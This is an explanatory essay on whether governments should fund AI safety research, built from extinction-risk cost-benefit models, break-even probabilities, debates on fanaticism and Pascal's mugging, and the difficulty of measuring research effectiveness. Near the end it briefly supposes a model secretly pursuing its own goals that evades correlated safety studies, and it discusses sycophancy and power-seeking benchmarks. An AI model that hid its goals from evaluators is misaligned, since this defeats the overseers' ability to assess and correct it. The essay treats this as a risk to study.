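| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
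| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Halving the risk has the same effect on the budget as halving the value of life, because only their product matters. More effective spending can lower the best budget, from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because less money is needed.

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar costs more than it saves. With the other inputs at their baseline values, this happens if the initial risk is below about 0.24 percent (0.33 percent by the paper's approximation), if the removable share of the risk is a fifth of its baseline value, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

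To allow for uncertainty about the inputs, Jones used a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8 percent. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of one percent of US GDP.

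### A problem with the units

These budgets look too large for the inputs that produce them. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. If extinction would cost 120 years of GDP, that reduction is worth 0.25 percent of 120, or 0.3 years of GDP, less than a third of its price. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60 percent of a year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, more than two and a half times as much.

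The discrepancy seems to come from the treatment of time. The value of life enters the model as a multiple of one year's consumption, while the spending reduces consumption in each of ten years. If we measure both over the same period, the first dollar spent in the baseline case returns about 42 cents, and the best budget is zero in every case in the table. With the other inputs at baseline, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The rough calculation changes too, because its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's GDP, equivalent to about 0.18 percent a year for ten years.

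A large budget can still be justified if the risk is higher, if the government also values future generations, or if the first research projects are much more effective than later ones. The model's curve is quite pessimistic about those first projects. In the baseline case, the running example's small budget of 0.1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would remove only about 0.35 percent of the risk. In the optimistic case, it would remove 5 percent. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the far future. Whether they are right about AI depends heavily on what the first billions would achieve.

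### What governments pay for safety

The other large input is the value of life. Governments may value lives differently when the risk is extinction than when they set rules on car or aircraft safety. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) tests this with asteroid defence. The chance of an impact that kills all or many Americans is about 2.4 in a million each year. If NASA's programme has halved that chance, at a total cost of $3 billion, it saves about 4,100 expected lives over ten years, at roughly $0.75 million each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

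If the lower figure were right, the loss in the running example would be 12 years of GDP instead of 120. Chevalier suggests that spending may be low because people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or because they are poor at judging small probabilities. Countries may also wait for others to pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Only the first explanation is a reason to use a lower value when deciding what a government *should* spend.

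Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence on the other side. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though there is little reason to think that amount was optimal. Lashkari doubts the parallel because Covid caused identifiable deaths and the costs of responding to it were well defined. Climate change may be a closer comparison, and the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on it. Lashkari adds that most proposals for making AI safer would affect how fast companies develop it. If so, making AI safer would mean delaying its benefits as well as spending money.

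### Whether to build it at all

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner start from an earlier decision. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner acting for all humanity decides whether to develop transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. If AI takes over the important decisions, growth might rise from 1.75 percent a year to 30 percent, but a misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, which the paper treats as realistic, the planner goes ahead only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. (One passage of the April 2026 version misprints this as 0.0028 percent.)

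Risk aversion here describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to 45 percent, while raising it to 2 lowers the acceptable risk to about 0.001 percent. This is because satisfaction has an upper limit when risk aversion is above 1. If people are already near that limit, faster growth can add little, while extinction would take away nearly everything. The acceptable risk also falls in an earlier model by Jones with 10 percent growth, from 33 percent when risk aversion is 1 to at most 2 percent when it is 2 or 3. But if AI also halved death rates, even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25 percent risk, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

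The 0.28 percent figure depends on how close people are to the limit today. *The Economics of p(doom)* measures consumption in multiples of subsistence. Its results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, as if someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If the multiple were 100, the acceptable risk would be about 6 percent.

A government that cannot stop AI development has more use for the paper's estimates of willingness to pay. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The share comes from a short formula:

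share given up = 1 − e^(−p × (L + g/r))

Here p is the risk, L (about 10.8) is the logarithm of today's consumption in multiples of subsistence, g is the growth rate of 30 percent and r is the discount rate of 3 percent. So g/r is 10, and nearly half of the amount in brackets comes from the expected boom. The boom also makes the sacrifice easier to bear, because people who gave up 87.5 percent of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years.

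The planner would also pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year in a case with much lower risks, a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of extinction fifty years later. This figure assumes that AI is certain to take over, which puts the total risk at about 2 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* links the case to Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent, but it reaches 0.01 percent, a risk roughly 200 times smaller, by assuming only a 0.5 percent chance that AI takes over at all.

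All of these payments are for eliminating the risk entirely, so they set an upper limit on what a solution to alignment would be worth. A research budget that removes a twentieth of the risk needs a separate calculation.

### Working backwards to a threshold

So far each calculation has started from a probability, the input that people trust least. Break-even analysis starts from the budget instead and asks how high the probability must be for the budget to pay for itself:

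break-even probability = extra cost / (extra effectiveness × loss from a catastrophe)

Take the running example in its optimistic case, where the large budget removes 20 percent of the risk and the small one removes 5 percent. The small budget costs 0.01 years of GDP, so it beats spending nothing when the risk is above

0.01 / (0.05 × 120) = 0.17 percent

Moving from the small budget to the large one costs another 0.09 and removes another 15 percent of the risk. That is worthwhile above

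0.09 / (0.15 × 120) = 0.5 percent

Comparing the large budget only with spending nothing gives a threshold that is too low, 0.42 percent. Between 0.42 and 0.5 percent, the small budget is better than either.

| Ten-year risk | Loss with nothing extra | Loss with small budget | Loss with large budget | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.110 | Nothing extra |
| 0.38% | 0.456 | 0.443 | 0.465 | Small |
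| 3% | 3.60 | 3.43 | 2.98 | Large |
| 12% | 14.40 | 13.69 | 11.62 | Large |

The median forecast of extinction by AI was 0.38 percent among the tournament's superforecasters, below the 0.5 percent threshold, and 3 percent among its AI experts, above it. A government that trusts the superforecasters should choose the small budget, and one that trusts the experts should choose the large one. Both figures are above 0.17 percent, so either forecast justifies spending something.

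If the risk were spread evenly over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, however, these forecasts would come to about 0.05 percent per decade for the superforecasters and 0.38 percent for the experts. The superforecasters' figure would then justify no extra spending and the experts' only the small budget, unless research done in this decade also lowered the risk in later ones.

Break-even analysis is useful because people can agree that the risk is above or below a threshold without agreeing on its size. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can both support the large budget. The threshold question is also easier for forecasters to answer. A finance ministry can ask whether the ten-year risk is above 0.5 percent, and end the discussion if everyone it trusts gives the same answer.

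When they give different answers, the ministry still has to decide whom to believe. A critic who thinks the evidence supports no number won't say whether the risk is above or below the threshold. People may also dispute the threshold. If the large budget removes only 5 percent of the risk and the small one 1.25 percent, the thresholds rise to 0.67 and 2 percent. If the loss is 12 years of GDP, as the asteroid comparison suggests, they are 1.7 and 5 percent even in the optimistic case. If the research backfires, no probability is high enough to justify either budget. So break-even analysis can settle an argument about probability only among people who roughly agree on how effective the research is and on the value of what is at stake.

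### Averaging an uncertain probability

Suppose a minister finds the superforecasters and the AI experts equally credible. The minister can calculate expected value without choosing between them, because the loss from each option rises in proportion to the risk. An even chance of 0.38 or 3 percent has the same expected loss as a known risk of 1.69 percent, which is above the 0.5 percent threshold, so the large budget is best. Even a 5 percent weight on the experts' figure would bring the average just above the threshold.

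The average budget from a Monte Carlo simulation can differ from the best budget for a planner who does not know the inputs. In Jones's published results, the best budget is 23.2 percent of GDP if the risk is 2 percent and zero if there is no risk, which averages to 11.6 percent. But a planner who thinks the two cases equally likely must choose one budget for an average risk of 1 percent, and the model's best budget for that risk is 15.8 percent. The reported Monte Carlo average of 8.1 percent is likewise an average of the budgets that would be best if the planner knew the inputs. A third of the runs have a best budget of zero, but this does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that a planner who does not know the inputs should spend nothing.

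Some people who study AI risk object that averages are misleading here. Their argument adapts a 2018 analysis by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. The number of civilisations is estimated by multiplying several uncertain factors, and a very low value for any one of them makes the product tiny. There may therefore be a good chance that we are alone, even if the average estimate is large. If an AI catastrophe also requires several things to go wrong, most combinations of plausible probabilities for those things may give a very low overall risk.

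Suppose that four protections would all have to fail, and that each has either a 5 percent or a 65 percent chance of failing. The two are equally likely, and the answer for one protection tells us nothing about the others. This gives 16 equally likely combinations:

| Protections with a 65% chance of failing | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.008% |
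| 2 | 6 | 0.11% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 17.9% |

In 11 of the 16 combinations, the risk is at most 0.11 percent and spending nothing extra is best. The median risk is also 0.11 percent, as is the geometric mean, which people who make this argument sometimes use as a summary. But the ordinary average is 1.5 percent, and about three-quarters of it comes from the single worst combination. In the optimistic case of the running example, the expected loss is 1.80 years of GDP with no extra spending, 1.72 with the small budget and 1.54 with the large one. The objection is right that we may well live in a low-risk world, and the large budget will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. But a government that does not know which combination is true should still choose it, because it has the lowest expected loss.

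The spread does matter if the government can learn more before it spends. If it could find out which of the 16 combinations was true, it would choose the large budget in five of them and spend nothing in the other eleven. The expected loss would fall from 1.54 to 1.48 years of GDP, so the information is worth about 0.06 years, more than half the cost of the large budget. It would be worth nothing if the government already knew that the risk was 1.5 percent.

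Critics of the argument also question whether the inputs vary independently. Someone who is too optimistic about one protection may be too optimistic about all of them. Suppose it is equally likely that all four protections have a 5 percent chance of failing or that all four have a 65 percent chance. The average risk is then 8.9 percent, compared with 1.5 percent if each has the average 35 percent chance of failing. Leaving out other routes to catastrophe also makes the result too low.

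A correct average risk is not enough to calculate the expected benefit if the research's effectiveness varies with the risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 3 percent, and the large budget removes 20 percent of it in one case and nothing in the other. If the research works only when the risk is 3 percent, the expected benefit is 0.36 years of GDP, well above the cost of 0.10 years. If it works only when the risk is 0.01 percent, the expected benefit is about 0.001 years, even though the average risk and average effectiveness are the same. This second pattern is quite plausible for alignment research, because the harder alignment is, the higher the risk and the less the research may achieve.

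## Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The loss of 120 years of GDP in the running example counts only people now alive, but extinction would also prevent every later generation. If humanity could otherwise survive at its present size for another 80 million years, or about a million successive lifetimes, those generations might multiply the loss a million times. The break-even probability falls by the same factor. In the optimistic case, the large budget now beats the small one whenever the risk is above

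0.09 / (0.15 × 120,000,000) = 0.0000005 percent

or one in 200 million, instead of 0.5 percent. The sceptic's 0.01 percent is 20,000 times higher than that. Effectiveness hardly matters either. At the sceptic's risk, removing a fifth of the danger saves an expected 2,400 years of GDP at a price of 0.10. The large budget would be worth buying if it had a one-in-24,000 chance of working that well and otherwise did nothing.

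Larger stakes also magnify any harm the budget does. Suppose the large budget will either remove 5 percent of the sceptic's risk or add 5 percent to it. If the chance that it helps is 51 percent, it saves an expected 12 years of GDP, but at 49 percent it destroys about 12. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so the calculation can come out for or against the budget on almost any evidence.

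### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh every ordinary consideration. The best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), which credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the name. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal declines. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal sensibly replies that such a large payment is much less likely to arrive.

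The mugger gets round this by fixing the probability before he names the reward. He claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day, so his expected gain is 1,000/10 − 1 = 99 days, and he hands them over.

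Pascal could have assigned lower probabilities to larger promises. If his probability fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no offer would be large enough to persuade him. He could also have replied that an equally unlikely being might reward him for keeping the wallet. A funder can't rely on that second reply where there is real evidence that research helps more than it harms. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* brings the story closer to real funding decisions. Its mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals to "plausible facts about the long-term future" and a minute chance of affecting it, rather than to magic.

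### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman derived unlimited stakes from uncertainty about future consumption in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Changes in consumption might follow an ordinary bell curve, but researchers have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible widths produces a curve with "fat tails", on which probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Each extra unit of consumption also becomes more valuable as people become poorer, and in the far tail this value rises faster than the probability falls. Therefore, according to what Weitzman calls the dismal theorem, there is no limit to how much society should give up today to secure one more unit of future consumption.

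*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) gives a simpler version that shows when the sum becomes infinite. Suppose each halving of consumption is eight times less likely than the one before. If risk aversion is 4, each halving is also eight times as bad as the one before, so every step adds the same amount to the expected loss and the total is infinite. If risk aversion is 2, each halving is only twice as bad, so each step adds a quarter as much as the one before and the total is finite.

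Nordhaus used falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. The estimates varied, but at a typical value, similar to the one above, the expected loss would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4. Nordhaus thinks people are normally less risk-averse than that. The data are fair evidence about wars and commodity crashes, after which other countries can send aid, but provide little evidence about extinction, which no country in the sample experienced.

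Two of Nordhaus's other points apply more easily to AI. First, under the theorem's assumptions, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Second, the theorem does not include policies. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they are equally bad under every budget and shouldn't affect how much to spend, and the same is true of any AI catastrophe that research could not prevent. Giving up expected value would not necessarily help, since maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome, also depends on extreme cases.

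Weitzman had anticipated the complaint about infinity. His paper sets a floor on consumption, based on the value people place on their own lives. With risk aversion of 2, the floor is 1 percent of today's consumption if a life is worth 100 years of consumption, and 0.1 percent if it is worth 1,000 years. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer now depends on "parameters that we really do not understand". Weitzman (2011) later said he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities. Nordhaus does not dismiss those ideas, and lists "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids among the possibilities that deserve careful attention.

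The running example already has such a limit. It counts only the deaths of people now alive, so the loss cannot exceed 120 years of GDP, even with fat tails. If a government also counts future generations, the cap rises a millionfold, and the recommended investment rises too.

### Estimates that look too good

*The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), by James Smith and Robert Winkler, describes one way that honest calculations can overstate benefits. Suppose a funder compares ten research programmes, each of which would actually remove 5 percent of the risk. The funder's estimates are right on average but typically miss by 5 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 12.7 percent, but the programme the funder picks on that basis will still remove only 5 percent. With a hundred programmes, the highest estimate would average 17.5 percent. Estimates for more speculative programmes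 have larger errors, so the programme that ranks first is more likely to have the highest estimate because of an error.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related case in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. Karnofsky's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing it. If both follow bell curves and the prior is centred on zero, the rule is:

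adjusted estimate = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

If the estimate that the large budget is 20 percent effective could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points, and the effects of comparable programmes typically lie within 5 points of zero, the adjusted figure is 20 × 25 / (25 + 100), or 4 percent. The 5 points are a guess, since alignment research has no record from which to calculate them, but using the unadjusted 20 percent amounts to guessing that such effects have no limit.

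The same rule makes the mugger's larger promises worth less if the error grows in proportion to the claim. With a prior variance of 1, a claimed benefit of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. This result depends on the prior being a bell curve, which has thin tails. If the prior has a fat tail, which allows for the occasional enormous benefit, the adjustment may only divide every claim by the same factor, and a large enough promise is again worth accepting. Karnofsky's remedy therefore works against extreme claims only for someone who has already ruled out the fat-tailed uncertainty that Weitzman describes.

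### The price of avoiding fanaticism

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to reject, even though it is unattractive. Suppose you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks worth taking, because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

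There are only three ways to respond. The first is to adopt a *reckless* theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one and implies that the whole series of trades is worth making. The second is to adopt a *timid* theory, which implies that at least one of the trades is not worth making, however large the reward. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

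Timid theories usually put an upper limit on value, which leads to strange choices even when the probabilities aren't tiny. Suppose that 10 billion years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit, and you can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you either 10 billion years of happy life or an hour of misery. The second gives you either 10⁸⁰ years of happy life or an hour and one second of misery. Under such a theory, you should choose the first, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra years of happy life. The value of helping people on Earth could also depend on how much good had already happened in distant galaxies.

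Recklessness also has problems. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every outcome is finite. A player who goes by expected value would therefore always swap their result for a new gamble, even though the new gamble is no better than the one they just played.

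*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that fanaticism is still the least bad choice. The paper begins with a donor who can spend $2,000 on bed nets and save one life for certain, or on research with a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson argues that our reluctance to fund the research is poor evidence against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

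Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism can lead you to make a choice while knowing that you would change your mind if you learned more. Suppose you reject fanaticism and judge that some long shot is no better than a modest certain good. You are also unsure how much happiness there was in the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation, which nothing you do can change. If you are unsure enough, in a suitable way, adding that unknown amount to both options makes the long shot more likely to push the world's total value above any level you name, so it is clearly the better choice. Yet if archaeologists could tell you the true amount, you would go back to judging the long shot no better, whatever they had found.

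This may happen at probabilities that matter for the running example, where the break-even probability with a million-fold loss was one in 200 million. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's estimate that our actual uncertainty about distant events is wide enough to favour long shots with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and probably those with much lower odds.

The Indus Valley argument is not decisive, because the player of the St Petersburg gamble is also certain to change their mind. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) finds that the general principles behind this argument and behind Beckstead and Thomas's point about distant galaxies are inconsistent with fanaticism. Only narrower versions of the two arguments can be defended. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* recommends an intermediate position, on which a person may have no settled preference between the long shot and the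 certain good. This avoids some of the paradoxes, but a finance minister choosing between budgets would learn only that either was permissible.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

The philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith propose a simpler solution, which is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that each of us lives only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-quadrillion bets to average out. Smith argues that people with limited time cannot calculate every probability exactly, so any workable rule must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson objects that this margin would need its own margin, and so on until we could ignore everything.

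Someone also has to choose the cutoff. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton's cutoff is about one in two quadrillion, which is just high enough to rule out the mugger's offer but far too low to exclude a probability of one in 200 million. Buffon's would stop many more arguments from enormous stakes, but it equals the sceptic's level of risk in the running example, which no one would call a fantasy.

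Whether a risk falls below Buffon's cutoff also depends on how the risk is divided. A 1 percent risk of catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly, is about 0.0084 percent a month. Under the cutoff, a government that plans ten years ahead has to take the risk seriously, while one that decides month by month can ignore it every month. Dividing the same risk among 200 different ways of losing control, at 0.005 percent each, would also put every part below the cutoff.

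Beckstead and Thomas fix part of this problem by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the list. The 200 routes are about equally bad, so they are grouped together and their probabilities add up to 1 percent. The revised rule still gives odd results near the cutoff, where a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives can be worth less than a very slightly higher chance of creating one. The rule also doesn't help the government that decides every month.

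A funder also has to decide which probability the cutoff applies to. Ten years of the large budget would come to about $3.1 trillion in the United States, or 310,000 grants averaging $10 million. If that spending lowered the risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, the average grant would lower it by about one in 155 million. If the cutoff applies to the difference each grant makes, a funder following Buffon's rule would reject every grant, although together they would prevent a fifth of the danger. If it applies to the catastrophe itself, every grant passes, but so does the argument from future generations, since a 1 percent chance of losing them is not small. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen likewise argues that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat the case for giving the far future great weight.

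### When later risks stay high

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people matter as much as we do, but questions how many of them there will be. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that a civilisation that survives one danger still has to survive the next. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, surviving the present century is worth on average 1/r centuries of human life.

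If the risk is 10 percent in every century, surviving this one is worth ten centuries. Removing a fifth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 centuries. If the risk is 50 percent, removing a fifth of it raises the chance by 10 points, but survival is worth only two centuries, so the gain is still 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Greater pessimism about every century therefore gives no extra reason to reduce the risk in this one.

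In the running example, if we value each century's people as highly as those now alive, the multiplier on the loss is also 1/r:

| Risk in each later century | Multiplier on the loss | Break-even risk for the large budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.25% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | One in 200 million |

The loss would be a million times larger only if humanity got through its present dangers and then stayed almost perfectly safe for millions of years. Some people expect this, for example because well-aligned AI might protect us from later threats, or because settlements on other planets could not all perish at once. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a lasting fall in risk is weak.

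Even weak evidence for this hopeful story may be enough to keep the expected stakes high. Suppose a government gives the story a 1 percent chance and otherwise expects a risk of 10 percent a century. The average multiplier is still about 10,000, nearly all of it from the hopeful story, and the break-even risk is one in two million. Thorstad's argument makes enormous stakes much less likely, but by itself it doesn't settle how to act on a small chance that they are real, so the dispute over fanaticism arises again.

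### A 1 percent risk to people now alive

A government that puts the ten-year risk at 1 percent and counts only people now alive, as Jones's main results do, expects to lose 1.2 years of GDP. If the large budget removes a fifth of the risk, it saves 0.24 years of GDP and costs 0.10. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 500, while the mugger's chance of paying was one in 10 quadrillion, so the budget is not a Pascal's mugging. Acting on much longer odds than one in 500 is not always fanatical, either. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risks to voting in an election, which few people consider fanatical although one vote hardly ever decides the result.

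The mugging, the dismal theorem and Thorstad's argument don't affect this budget, because it doesn't rely on tiny probabilities, unlimited losses or distant generations. Probability cutoffs don't affect it either, provided that nobody first splits the risk or the spending into small pieces. Weitzman's worry applies only in a modest form, in that the answer depends on the value of 120.

The optimizer's curse is different. It applies to any uncertain estimate, and at these stakes it can change the decision:

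| Effectiveness of the large and small budgets | Loss with nothing extra | Loss with small budget | Loss with large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated: 20% and 5% | 1.200 | 1.150 | 1.060 |
| Adjusted: 4% and 1% | 1.200 | 1.198 | 1.252 |

The large budget is clearly the best of the three under the original estimates but the worst after the adjustment, when even the small budget barely pays for itself. The government's belief about the risk is the same in both rows.

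At the sceptic's 0.01 percent probability of catastrophe, neither budget is worth its cost if we count only people now alive, even with the optimistic estimates of effectiveness. A government that accepts the sceptic's estimate but wants to spend more has to justify the spending by its benefits to future generations, and so has to answer all of these objections.

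## Estimating what the money would achieve

Lowering the large budget's estimated effectiveness from 20 to 4 percent reversed the decision because what matters in the running example is the product of risk and effectiveness. The large budget costs 0.09 years of GDP more than the small one and has four times the effect, so it is worth the extra money when

risk × effectiveness > 0.09 / (0.75 × 120) = 0.1 percentage points

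It can meet this condition by removing 20 percent of a 0.5 percent risk, 5 percent of a 2 percent risk, or 1 percent of a 10 percent risk. A tenfold error about effectiveness therefore distorts the calculation as much as a tenfold error about the risk.

The effectiveness of the research is at least as hard to estimate as the probability of catastrophe. It is the difference between a future with the research and a future without it, and only one of them will happen. If the risk is 3 percent, there will probably be no catastrophe whichever budget the government chooses, so ten years without one would be very little evidence of whether the research worked.

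Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research and shows what this means for a regulator. In the paper's scenario, safety research has to make the most advanced model 57 times less dangerous, which takes about 5.8 halvings of the danger. If a lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the task takes at least 17 months. The regulator allows 30 months for development, so the lab cannot meet both the limit on danger and the deadline if the research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed. The assumed productivity comes from another group's judgments, not data.

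### Spending that changes nothing

Research may produce no usable results, or only weak ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 tests of AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In several of those tests, safety measures added to an agent's instructions cut unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 percent. Results from such simple fixes are weak evidence of what a large research programme might find, but they are a reason not to assume large effects.

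Good results may also come too late to prevent much of the risk. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over ten years, and researchers find a method that removes a quarter of the remaining danger. Finding it after two years removes 20 percent of the ten-year risk, while finding it after eight removes only 5 percent. The optimistic and middle cases in the running example could describe the same discovery made six years apart.

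Labs may not adopt the results. A method that slows a model or takes compute away from customers costs a lab money, and a lab in another country may never hear of the method or may ignore it. If the labs that use a method account for a tenth of the total danger, and the method halves the danger from those labs, it removes only 5 percent of the total.

Finally, there may not be enough qualified people to hire. One recent study paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, or about $300,000 for a full-time year. At that rate, 1 percent of US GDP would employ about a million people, and even the small budget would employ about 100,000. Much of the money would go to compute instead, but using it would also require people who know what to run. If the money beyond the small budget only raised salaries, the large budget would remove no more risk than the small one, so the small one would be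 better at every level of risk.

The research reduces risk only if it succeeds, arrives in time and gets used, so the chances of these three things must be multiplied. Suppose research that meets all three conditions would remove 20 percent of the risk. If the chances are 50, 60 and 50 percent, none of which looks especially pessimistic, the expected reduction is only 3 percent, and the probability of catastrophe above which the large budget beats the small one rises from 0.5 to 3.3 percent.

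### Spending that adds to the danger

Capability spillover is the most familiar way for safety work to backfire. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and may help labs build more powerful systems sooner. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and that spillovers change which rules on compute a regulator can feasibly adopt.

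The less risk a programme directly removes, the less spillover it takes to make the programme harmful overall. A programme that directly removes 20 percent of the risk still helps unless spillover raises the remaining risk by more than 25 percent. If it directly removes only 5 percent, an increase of about 5.3 percent is enough to make it harmful. People also disagree about whether spillover is bad. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible would count better AI products as a benefit, which the running example leaves out.

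False reassurance is harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In one, researchers find no solution and know it, so the lab can still hold the system back. In the other, they have a convincing safety assessment with an undetected error, and the lab deploys a dangerous system. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment an error might come to light only after deployment, when it is too late to correct.

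One source of error is evidence that looks more independent than it is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten studies all find nothing wrong. Each study would miss a dangerous model half the time but would never raise a false alarm. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.01 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all ten rest on a shared mistaken assumption that prevents them from detecting the problem. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 2.2 percent, roughly 200 times higher. An assessor who overlooks the shared assumption could approve the model in good faith, even if every study reported its results accurately.

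Even sound research can speed up deployment. If a new method halves the monthly risk from a system, a lab may release it sooner. If the system is then in use for four years of the decade instead of two, the extra time cancels the gain.

### Measuring safety separately from capability

Many safety scores rise as models become more capable, so a funder cannot assume that a higher score came from the research it paid for. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical.

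| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
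| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, which is lower than the first four "safety" benchmarks' correlations with capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

When a benchmark correlates highly with capability, a rising score is poor evidence that a grant achieved anything, because a larger model might have scored just as well. Progress on the last two benchmarks is more informative, since more capable models tended to do worse on them. The study did not measure spillover, because a high correlation doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable.

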